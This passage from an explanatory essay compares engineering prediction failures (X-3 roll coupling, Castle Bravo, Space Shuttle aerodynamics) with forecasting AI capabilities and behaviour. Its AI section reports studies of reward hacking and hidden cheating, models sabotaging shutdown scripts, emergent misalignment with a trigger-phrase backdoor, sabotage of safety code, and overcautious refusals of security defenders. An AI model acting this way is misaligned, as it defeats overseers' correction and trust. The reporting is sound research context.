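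Phillips correctly predicted the type of aircraft, the manoeuvre and the motion six years in advance. His equations also gave designers a way to calculate which rates of roll were dangerous, but they did not use it.

Designers in 1948 had little reason to apply the theory, because most aircraft had more of their mass in the wings and few combined a slender shape with fast rolls at high altitude. Applying it also required good figures for the aircraft's stability near the speed of sound, where wind tunnels were unreliable, and a full calculation by hand was laborious. Probably the most important reason was that no standard requirement made designers check rolling in combination with the other motions, which they usually analysed separately. As at Tacoma Narrows, engineers could have read about the danger, but nobody had to calculate its size before the machine was built.

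Even a warning that everyone accepts may not prevent an accident. Engineers had used a simulator to show Milburn Apt how inertia coupling could make him lose control of the Bell X-2. In September 1956, two years after the X-3 flight, he flew the X-2 and became the first pilot to exceed three times the speed of sound. He turned while still flying very fast, lost control through inertia coupling and died.

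### The reaction missing from the Castle Bravo calculation

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout fell on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium and deuterium then fuse and release energy. The other 60% was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. But a fast enough neutron can break lithium-7 apart:

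neutron + lithium-7 → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

This requires a neutron with an energy of about 2.8 million electronvolts, and the fusion of deuterium and tritium releases neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts. The bomb therefore made far more tritium than its designers had calculated. The extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel.

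The range of 4 to 8 megatons reflected the designers' uncertainty about the reactions they had included. Measuring those reactions more precisely would have narrowed the range without bringing it closer to the actual yield of 15 megatons. The first full-scale American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, could not have exposed the mistake, because its main fuel was liquid deuterium and contained no lithium. A laboratory experiment that fired fast neutrons at lithium-7 could have exposed it.

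Engineers can predict from a theory only the effects it includes. Phillips found the danger in fast rolls by restoring terms that the usual equations of flight left out, while the designers of the Bravo bomb missed a danger because they had omitted a term. Sibly and Walker's point about neglected factors therefore applies to changes in speed or energy as much as to longer spans. The Space Shuttle's designers learned this on the craft's first re-entry, when the chemistry of very hot air changed how it balanced.

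### Predictions of AI misbehaviour

AI developers have no equations for a model's behaviour like the ones Phillips had for a rolling aircraft. Their scaling laws relate a model's average error to its size and training data, but do not predict whether it will cheat or disobey. Theoretical warnings about misbehaviour are mostly verbal arguments about what a system will do if training rewards it for reaching a goal.

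The oldest of these arguments concerns flawed rewards. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine would pursue the purpose people had put into it, even if they wanted something else. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues (2016), called the problem reward hacking. In one of its examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its vision.

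A simple example shows why training could produce this. Suppose a model attempts a hard programming task 10,000 times, and one attempt solves it honestly while ten fool the automatic check. Ten of the eleven rewarded attempts are then cheats, and training makes similar attempts more likely. A developer could predict how serious the problem would be by estimating both rates in advance, but those estimates would have to come from outside this argument.

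By 2025 the behaviour was easy to find. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in June of that year that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on one set of research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was partly because o3 could see the scoring program in the research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, but it found the correct answer in the scorer's memory and returned that instead.

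The prediction was therefore right about the kind of behaviour, but it was not useful for timing, since Wiener gave no date and small learning systems were already exploiting faulty rewards by 2016. It also did not specify what form the behaviour would take. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described a model that wrote out its plans to cheat in plain English before carrying them out, which allowed another model to catch it. When they penalised it for writing such plans, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The theory also did not predict calculator hacking, a later OpenAI model's habit of using its web browser to do sums.

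The theory was least helpful for predicting how often the behaviour would occur. METR's two rates for the same model differ by a factor of about 40, and nobody could have derived either from Wiener's argument. Testers can still use the argument to decide where to look, which is at hard tasks whose checks the model can see or change.

A second prediction is that AI systems will resist being switched off. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and then warned them that the computer was about to shut down. The model o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When it was told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

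These results resemble what Omohundro described, but the cause may be different. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined a version of the experiment and suspected that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the machine shut down. When they stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Training that rewards a model for completing tasks could explain the sabotage without any general drive for self-preservation. A developer needs to know which explanation is right, because clearer instructions would resolve a conflict between instructions but might do little about a drive for self-preservation.

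In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while people were testing it and could still correct it, then pursue other aims once it was powerful enough. Models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which would make such behaviour possible but does not show that they have hidden aims.

All these predictions described a kind of behaviour but not how often it would happen, which developers had to measure. They were still useful, because someone who had read the 2016 paper would have known to check whether a coding model could edit its own tests. Phillips gave the X-3's designers better guidance by telling them which measurements to make and what result would be dangerous.

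### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, reported a form of misbehaviour that hardly anyone had predicted. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples did not discuss ethics, people or AI.

The model learned to write insecure code, as one would expect, but it also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazis and dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight questions the researchers had selected, another model classified about 20% of the answers as misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful to people. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave no such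 answers to the eight questions. Other models showed the effect too, often less strongly.

The researchers then varied the training. A model trained on secure code behaved normally. A model trained on the same insecure code also behaved normally, almost always, if the users in its training examples said they needed the code for a computer security class. The insecure code therefore could not explain the result by itself, and it mattered whether the answers in the examples seemed to deceive the user. The researchers also trained a model that behaved badly only when the request contained a particular phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model as safe.

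Before publishing, Betley and his colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones among plausible alternatives, and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the references to Hitler. These ratings are better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had expected the results, but a rating of surprise is not a probability. A good forecaster would also have had to think of the experiment, and Betley and his colleagues had themselves found the effect by accident.

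Explanations followed within months. In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside misaligned models that they called a "toxic persona", because it was strongest on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing this activity made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and training on deceptive code strengthened a malicious one, which then influenced its answers to other questions. Further training on a few hundred good examples reversed most of the misalignment.

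Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and in models far smaller than GPT-4o. Some of their models gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. They also found it harder to train a model to give bad advice on only one subject than to make it bad in general, unless they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Perhaps training produces a general tendency to do harm more easily than a narrow one. This explanation is compatible with the persona explanation, but neither yet lets a developer calculate how misaligned a given set of examples will make a model.

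Researchers at Anthropic used these ideas in November 2025. They taught a model about ways to cheat and trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other situations, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of runs. If this broader misbehaviour came from what cheating implied about the model's character, it should decrease if the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable. When the researchers did this, most of the broader misbehaviour disappeared, even though the model kept cheating.

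## Extrapolating from scale models, with a margin for error

When engineers cannot calculate a value from theory, they can often measure it on a small model and work out what it will be on the full-size machine. NASA relied on this method for the Space Shuttle's Orbiter, the winged craft that carried astronauts into space and glided back to a runway. It first flew into orbit in April 1981, with two people on board. Most of the predictions for that flight were good, and the worst one went wrong because of an effect that the engineers knew about and had left a margin for.

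### A first flight with no smaller steps

Test pilots usually take a new aircraft towards its limits a little at a time, a practice called envelope expansion. Young, Underwood and colleagues explain in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle Orbiter* that this was not feasible for the Shuttle, because a launch committed it to a full flight, from ascent to landing. Engineers could rehearse only the end of the flight. In 1977 they released an Orbiter from the top of a Boeing 747, and its pilots glided it to a landing.

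NASA carried a crew on the Space Shuttle's first orbital flight instead of flying it uncrewed, as earlier launcher programmes had done. In *The Space Shuttle Launch Vehicle Aerodynamic Verification Challenges*, Wallace, Austin and colleagues attribute this decision to mission requirements, a compressed schedule and the consequences of losing a vehicle.

The re-entering Orbiter reached the first noticeable air at about 300,000 feet, travelling at Mach 27 (27 times the speed of sound). It flew with its nose about 40 degrees above its direction of travel to limit the heating, and lowered it as it slowed down. By Mach 2 it flew much more like an ordinary aircraft. For most of the roughly half-hour descent, the tail could not keep the craft pointing forwards, so computers steadied it with thrusters and control surfaces. The designers tuned the software to the predicted strength of each control,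 so a bad enough aerodynamic prediction could cause a loss of control.

By the Space Shuttle's first flight, engineers had run wind tunnels for about 46,000 hours, equivalent to more than five years of continuous use. The Orbiter took 24,900 of those hours, the complete launch vehicle 17,200, and the Orbiter's carrier aircraft 3,900. The programme used 101 models: 45 for aerodynamics, 34 for heating and 22 for structural vibration. The two most detailed, one at 2% of full size (about two and a half feet long) and the other at 5% (about six feet), reproduced the Orbiter's gaps and cavities. But only 18% of the Orbiter's aerodynamic testing was at hypersonic speeds, usually defined as above about Mach 5.

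### What a scale model has to match

Measurements on a small model carry over only if the air flows around it in the same pattern as around the real craft. Engineers check this with similarity parameters, which are dimensionless numbers that should be equal in both cases. One is the Mach number. Another is the Reynolds number,

Re = ρVL/μ

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the length of the craft and μ the viscosity, or stickiness, of the air. A model one-twentieth of full size, in the same air at the same speed, has one-twentieth of the Reynolds number. Engineers can make up the difference by compressing the air in the tunnel, but only as far as the tunnel allows.

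A mismatch in Reynolds number between a model and the full-scale vehicle can hide a real effect. Tests of small models at low speeds suggested that the Orbiter's tendency to point into the wind hardly changed as its nose came up. When engineers tested a model at nearly the full-scale Reynolds number, they found that this tendency weakened as the nose came up.

Thin air at high altitude lowers the Reynolds number in flight, so the tunnels could match it reasonably well above Mach 3. But above about Mach 10 the slow layer of air next to the craft's surface becomes thick enough to push the outer flow away and change the pressure. For speeds above Mach 15, the engineers therefore used a viscous interaction parameter:

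V′ = M√(C′/Re)

M is the Mach number, and C′ allows for the way viscosity changes with temperature. V′ is the usual symbol for the parameter, though it is not a speed. They chose V′ over a parameter with M³ in place of M because V′ agreed better with the total forces on the models.

The choice of parameter greatly affected which tunnel conditions made a good test. Suppose the Orbiter is flying at Mach 24 with a Reynolds number of 800,000, and C′ is the same in the tunnel as in flight. A Mach 10 tunnel would match V′ at a Reynolds number of about 139,000, but the rival parameter at about 4,200. The engineers' choice was therefore itself a prediction. Young and colleagues expected the tunnel results to be good at these speeds if V′ was the correct parameter.

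Neither parameter represents the chemistry of very hot air. At Mach 24, the shock wave ahead of the Orbiter heats the air until its molecules break apart. This lowers the air's ratio of specific heats, γ, which affects how its pressure changes as it expands. Ordinary air has a γ of 1.4. In *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995) calculated that γ fell in flight to 1.3 just behind the shock and to about 1.14 near the Orbiter's surface. It stayed close to 1.4 in the wind tunnels used for the predictions.

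The Shuttle's engineers knew about these *real-gas effects*. Their detailed study in 1974 indicated that hot air would push the nose up more than the tunnel tests suggested. But the computer programs of the day could handle only a limited range of shapes, so the engineers did not trust the result enough to correct their predictions.

### Two allowances for error

The designers were writing the control software while the Orbiter's shape was still changing. The software had to work even if the aerodynamic figures were somewhat wrong, so the designers had to estimate how wrong the figures might be. Young and colleagues believe the Orbiter was the first winged craft whose designers systematically developed and used such allowances for error.

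They calculated two allowances for each important aerodynamic quantity. One of these quantities was the pitching-moment coefficient, which measures how strongly the air turns the nose up or down:

C = pitching moment / (q × S × c)

Here q is the dynamic pressure, which depends on the air's density and speed. S is the wing area, and c is the average distance from the front of the wing to the back.

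Engineers called the smaller allowances *tolerances* and based them on disagreements between wind-tunnel tests. In one comparison, different organisations tested three models of different sizes in four tunnels. The pitching-moment coefficients differed by up to about 0.006. The engineers treated a spread like this as the minimum error to expect, since a prediction could hardly be more accurate than the tests behind it.

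The larger allowances, called *variations*, were estimates of the greatest difference that might reasonably occur between tunnel predictions and flight. A team from NASA, the Air Force and the main contractor, Rockwell, looked at how far earlier aircraft had differed from their tunnel predictions. They used only aircraft shaped somewhat like the Orbiter, which left them with few cases. The records for these were thin because checking the predictions had not been a major aim of most earlier flight tests. The team then used judgement to draw curves through the differences.

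These records stopped below Mach 3. At higher speeds the team usually multiplied the tolerances by 1.5, so a tolerance of 0.006 would become a variation of 0.009. For the hottest part of the descent, they added an allowance for real-gas effects on the nose-up side only, because that was the direction the 1974 study had indicated.

Multiplying the tolerances has a serious weakness. Tests in different tunnels can reveal errors peculiar to one tunnel or one model, but not an error that all the tunnels share. If six thermometers all read two degrees high, for example, the difference between their readings is zero, and multiplying it by 1.5 still gives zero. All the tunnels used to predict the Orbiter's behaviour had the same problem with hot air, so the part of the margin that covered hot air depended on a calculation the engineers did not fully trust.

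Gamble, Cooke and colleagues describe in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties* how engineers used the variations in flight simulators. Nine coefficients governed the Orbiter's response to sideways motion, its ailerons and its rudder. Setting each one to its highest or lowest value gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations at a single speed. The engineers chose 26 that looked especially troublesome and had pilots fly almost 600 simulated runs with them. They kept seven of the 26 for most of the formal tests.

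If the control system coped with the variations, it passed. If it failed, the engineers repeated the case with the smaller tolerances, and a second failure meant a redesign. When the system failed only with the variations, aerodynamics specialists discussed whether the case was realistic, and managers then decided whether to accept the risk or change the design.

These tests led to changes in the software and in the plans for the first flight. In some early simulations, a measure of how well the ailerons could control the craft changed sign near Mach 5, so the designers rewrote the software to start high-speed turns with thrusters instead. The engineers also chose a centre of gravity for the first flight that gave the controls more room for error, and planned no test manoeuvres for the first descent.

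### The instability near Mach 6

In January 1980, fifteen months before the flight, researchers at NASA's Langley laboratory were running their own tests of nose-high flight. They found that the Orbiter's directional stability at Mach 6 was very different from the figure in the official data book.

Earlier tests had turned the models at least 1 degree out of line with the airflow, and usually 2. The engineers had assumed that the sideways forces grew in proportion to the angle, but in some conditions this was true only up to half a degree. Suppose the moment straightening the craft is 1 unit at half a degree and still 1 unit at 2 degrees. Engineers who tested only at 2 degrees would calculate that the moment grows by 0.5 units per degree, when it actually grows by 2 units per degree up to half a degree and then stops growing.

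Langley's researchers and their colleagues found similar behaviour between Mach 2 and Mach 8, probably because swirling air from the craft was striking its tail. This mattered because the Orbiter controlled how far it glided by banking to one side and then reversing to bank to the other. Simulations showed that it could lose control during such a reversal near Mach 6 if the winds and other errors were also unfavourable. NASA changed the first flight's trajectory to avoid a reversal near that speed.

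Tens of thousands of hours of testing had missed the problem because the test angles were too far apart. NASA could act without a complete explanation by keeping the most dangerous manoeuvre out of that part of the flight.

### What happened in 1981

High in the atmosphere, the Orbiter's nose tended to rise more than predicted. Brauckmann and colleagues put the error in the pitching-moment coefficient at about 0.03. At a dynamic pressure of 20 pounds per square foot, that is a turning effect of about 64,000 foot-pounds, the same as hanging 640 pounds from the end of a 100-foot arm.

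The control system kept the craft balanced with the body flap, a hinged surface beneath the main engines at the tail. The flap had to move about twice as far as expected, and at Mach 23.7 it was at 16 degrees out of a maximum of 22.5. If its effect was proportional to its angle, the extra 8 degrees or so cancelled an error of 0.03, and the remaining 6.5 degrees could have cancelled about 0.024 more. The control surfaces on the wings could also have helped.

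The centre of pressure, where the air's total force acts, was up to 0.7% of the body length further forward than predicted. That is only about nine inches, but it was well outside the engineers' allowance for error. They had widened the allowance on the correct side, but it was still too small. They had also included the real-gas effect in the allowance and left it out of the central prediction. A known effect with a known direction should usually go into the prediction, with the allowance covering doubt about its size. The engineers' caution is understandable, though, because they had so little confidence in the size of this effect.

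The craft also swung up to 4 degrees sideways in flight when the thrusters started the first turn, compared with about 1 degree in the simulations. The engineers had misjudged how the thrusters' exhaust would disturb the air around the craft. They had scaled their tests of this effect using ratios of momentum and mass flow, but researchers who later studied the error concluded that nobody had yet identified the right similarity parameter.

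Wallace and colleagues describe a third error, during the ascent. The Shuttle climbed more steeply than planned and dropped its booster rockets at about 174,000 feet, some 10,000 feet higher than planned. The aerodynamic forces differed from the predictions by more than the variations. The engineers at first suspected a mistake in their analysis of the flight data, but later flights gave similar results. They traced at least part of the error to their wind tunnel simulations of the rockets' exhaust, which had not properly accounted for its heat.

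Over most of the descent, however, the predictions were accurate. The ratio of lift to drag stayed within the variations until the craft slowed to about the speed of sound. Below that speed the Orbiter glided 5 to 10% better than expected, largely because engineers had overestimated the drag from the steps and gaps between its heat-resistant tiles. They had predicted the rudder's effect well throughout. After four flights, Young and colleagues judged that the Orbiter's stability and control predictions were generally better than those for most other aircraft. The 46,000 hours of wind-tunnel testing had produced good predictions wherever the tunnels could reproduce the conditions of flight.

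### Finding the cause

The nose might plausibly have risen because of the very high speed, the thick layer of air along the surface, the hot air's chemistry, or a flap that had less effect than predicted. By 1983 one group of researchers had corrected tunnel data from Mach 8 for speed, viscosity and real-gas effects, and obtained a good prediction of the flap's position. This suggested that the known effects were enough to explain the rise, but did not clearly show which one mattered most.

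Brauckmann and colleagues separated the effects of Mach number, Reynolds number and γ with experiments in five wind tunnels. Raising the speed from Mach 6 to Mach 10 lifted the nose only slightly. Changing the Reynolds number altered the effect of the flap but made little difference when the flap was level. In a helium tunnel they came close to the Mach and Reynolds numbers of flight, but the nose went down relative to the flight result. Matching these two traditional parameters had made the prediction worse because helium has a γ of 1.667, higher than that of ordinary air, while the hot air around the Orbiter had a γ lower than that of ordinary air.

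They then used tetrafluoromethane, a heavy gas whose γ in the tunnel was about 1.15, close to the value in flight. Switching from air to this gas at Mach 6, with the Reynolds number unchanged, raised the nose by nearly the amount seen in 1981. Computer calculations of the flow gave a similar answer when the flap was down, as it had been in flight.

| Comparison | Increase in pitching-moment coefficient, flap level | Increase, flap at 16.3 degrees |
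|---|---|---|
| Heavy gas instead of air, in tunnels at Mach 6 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Flight conditions instead of tunnel conditions, by computer | 0.040 | 0.028 |

The calculations also showed that the lower γ reduced the pressure under the last fifth of the craft, so the tail had less support and the nose rose. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene, 1994) gave the same explanation, and its computed flap angles were within 10% of those in flight. The researchers already knew the flight results, so this is a weaker test than a prediction made beforehand. But the heavy-gas experiment did not depend on their program, and its results agreed with theirs.

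### What a margin covers

The oldest kind of margin is the safety factor, which is the strength of a part divided by the greatest load engineers expect it to carry. A beam that can hold 15 tons and is expected to carry at most 10 has a safety factor of 1.5. It will hold even if the load is 20% greater and the steel 15% weaker than expected, because 1.2 / 0.85 is about 1.41, which is less than 1.5.

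A safety factor can protect against causes that nobody foresaw. John Roebling designed the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be six times as strong as necessary. During construction, his son Washington discovered that a contractor had been supplying bad wire, much of which was already in the cables and could not be removed. Washington calculated that the cables would still be about five times as strong as necessary, and had extra wire added. Nobody had included fraud in the design calculations, but the safety factor still covered it because the bad wire reduced the cables' strength, which the factor had been applied to.

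A margin helps only against errors that affect the quantity to which engineers have added it. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could safely resist all static forces, but it still twisted in the wind. The spare travel in the Orbiter's flap could correct an unexpected pitching moment from any cause, but could not stop the craft from swinging sideways. The aerodynamic allowances could not protect against the leaking booster joint that destroyed the Shuttle Challenger in 1986.

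Margins also reduce performance. In the mid-1970s, Shuttle engineers found that the craft would have to climb with its nose 2 degrees below its direction of travel to limit the loads on its wings and on the struts holding the vehicle together. This reduced the payload by about 700 pounds. When they replaced the tolerances in these calculations with the larger variations, the angle became 3 degrees and the payload fell by about another 800 pounds. The engineers then learned from the first flights that some of the margin was unnecessary and that the wings needed more. Better figures for the pressure at the rear of the vehicle restored about 1,000 pounds of payload, but a new estimate of the wing loads required an angle of 5 degrees, which reduced the payload by about 1,100 pounds.

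### When a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Some AI developers now leave a margin when they classify their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for cyberattacks. Broadly, a model is rated High if it could remove major obstacles to large-scale attacks, and Critical if it could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Each level calls for stricter safeguards.

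In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) presents this as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began the release two days later with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

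This resembles how the Shuttle's engineers used the variations, because the decision depends on how capable the model might be as well as on the best estimate. OpenAI took the precaution for Astra more than three weeks before the classification. If it had waited for proof, the internal work would have continued under weaker controls during that time.

But a developer that says it "cannot rule out" a danger has not said how large the doubt is. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete 60% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and a new model completes 45%. Three teams repeat the test and get results between 42% and 48%. If the developer allows only for the differences between these results, which correspond to the Shuttle's tolerances, it can rule the danger out. Suppose also that five earlier models improved by 5, 8, 9, 12 and 20 percentage points after release, as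 users found better prompts and tools for them. If the new model improved by 20 points, it would reach 65%, so the developer could not rule the danger out.

The second set of figures, which corresponds to the variations, is harder to collect. A developer has to record its estimate before release, keep testing the model afterwards with better tools, and look for evidence of what people have done with it. Some of that evidence will be missing, because successful attackers seldom explain their methods and safeguards may prevent attempts that would have shown what the model could do. The task is easier for developers who replay past conversations to a model to estimate how often it will misbehave, since they can later count the same behaviour in real use.

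Even a good record of past predictions may not cover models as capable as the new one. Five earlier models that could not break into well-defended systems are like aircraft that never flew above Mach 3. The prediction errors for those models may be a poor guide to one that can break in, and multiplying them by 1.5 would be a guess. The tests may also share a fault, as the wind tunnels did. If every team gives the model two hours for a task it could complete in two days, their results may agree closely and all be too low.

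A margin on hacking ability covers only that ability. Refusing advanced cyber requests makes it harder for a user to misuse the model, but does not stop the model from exceeding its instructions during ordinary work, a risk that needs to be measured and controlled separately. A model that refuses to help attackers may also refuse people who are trying to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

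AI developers can leave their successors fuller records than the Shuttle's engineers had. For each model they classify as above a threshold as a precaution, they could write down the range of test results they expect from later, stronger attempts, then publish the actual results even if the model proves to have been well below the threshold.

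## Extrapolating from smaller and earlier AI models

Training one of the largest AI models costs so much that a developer rarely gets a second attempt, so it first trains a series of much smaller models and extrapolates from their results. This works very well for predicting the large model's average error on text, less well for its scores on particular tests, and least reliably for how it will tend to behave.

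### The scaling law for loss

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Pre-training lowers the average loss over an enormous amount of text.

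In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for the loss a model will have at the end of pre-training:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (or weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. It would remain even with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α determine how the loss falls as the model grows, and B and β do the same for the data. Hoffmann's group found these five constants, which no theory supplies, by fitting the formula to more than 400 models, the largest with a little over 16 billion parameters.

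DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had learned from 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) predicted that the same amount of computing would give a better result with a model a quarter of the size that learned from more than four times as much text. With the paper's published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7, β = 0.28), the formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained that model, called Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit and questioned the exact constants, but other groups have confirmed that model size and data should grow at about the same rate as computing increases.

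Before Chinchilla, developers followed a scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, which favoured very large models trained on relatively little data. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the law's error to measurements taken early in training, before the models had finished improving. The measurements were accurate but taken under unrepresentative conditions, as in a wind tunnel test that matches the wrong similarity parameter.

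OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss with a simpler law, L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing used in training, c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It made the prediction soon after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

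### From loss to behaviour

Loss is an average over every kind of text, so it can hide large changes in a particular skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain skill, and a model learns it so well that its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1. The average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice on the curve. Small differences in average loss can also matter a great deal. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is only slightly lower than Gopher's 1.99, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60%. Those scores could not have been calculated from the formula.

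*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) was the first full statement of this problem. The paper, from Anthropic, brought together points most of which other researchers had already made. Developers can predict that a larger model will be better on average, which encourages them to pay for it, but they cannot predict which specific abilities it will have. The paper compares this to the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

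Three-digit addition is a clear example of an ability that was hard to predict from smaller models. Every version of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Anyone who had only the models under 6 billion would have predicted that larger ones would also score near zero.

Developers can also extrapolate performance only on tasks that someone has thought to test. The makers of the game AI Dungeon trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, and players found that they could get it to discuss any topic with the right inputs. Ganguli and his colleagues warned that developers may release a model without knowing most of what it can do.

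### Abilities that appear suddenly

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In their examples, models performed at about chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better.

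People can easily misjudge why a model fails a test. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without the changes they had proposed.

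Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^20.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all 20 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
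|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 85% | 3.9% | 3 |
| 90% | 12.2% | 2 |
| 95% | 35.8% | 1 |
| 99% | 81.8% | 0.2 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests make this rise look even more sudden. At 70% accuracy per token, the model would answer about one question in 1,250 correctly, so a test of 100 questions would usually show no correct answers.

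Schaeffer and his colleagues checked this with GPT-3's arithmetic. The curve became smooth when they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. When they kept the strict marking but asked many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

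Their argument explains much of the sharpness, and gives forecasters a good reason to measure partial progress. But some tasks are all-or-nothing. A computer attack that is 95% correct may fail, so the danger depends on how often attacks succeed completely, which is shown in the middle column of the table. As accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the error rate falls by a factor of four, while complete successes become 31 times more common.

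A forecaster also has to know when the model will reach 95% on that task, which the general loss curve does not show. Even an accurate forecast of p may not be enough, because errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets every token right in 95% of its answers and every token wrong in the other 5% also has 95% accuracy per token, but it succeeds on 95% of questions instead of 36%. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that partial scores on a word-unscrambling task tracked complete success poorly.

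Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still answer incorrectly because its confidence in a wrong answer has grown faster. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies these shifts in confidence among the wrong answers as the reason such scores are hard to predict.

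Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Schaeffer and his colleagues had removed the jumps from one family of Google models by using the Brier score, which is based on how much probability a model gives to each answer. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same score to MMLU and a Chinese exam, and still found that performance began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition from different random starting points, and the results fell into two clusters even under a continuous score. If learning a skill depends partly on chance, a single run at each model size cannot show at what size the skill will appear.

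The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wei and his colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could hide gradual improvement, though they thought this was an incomplete explanation. A different scoring method can make a curve smoother, but a forecaster still has to find the right method before the large model exists.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

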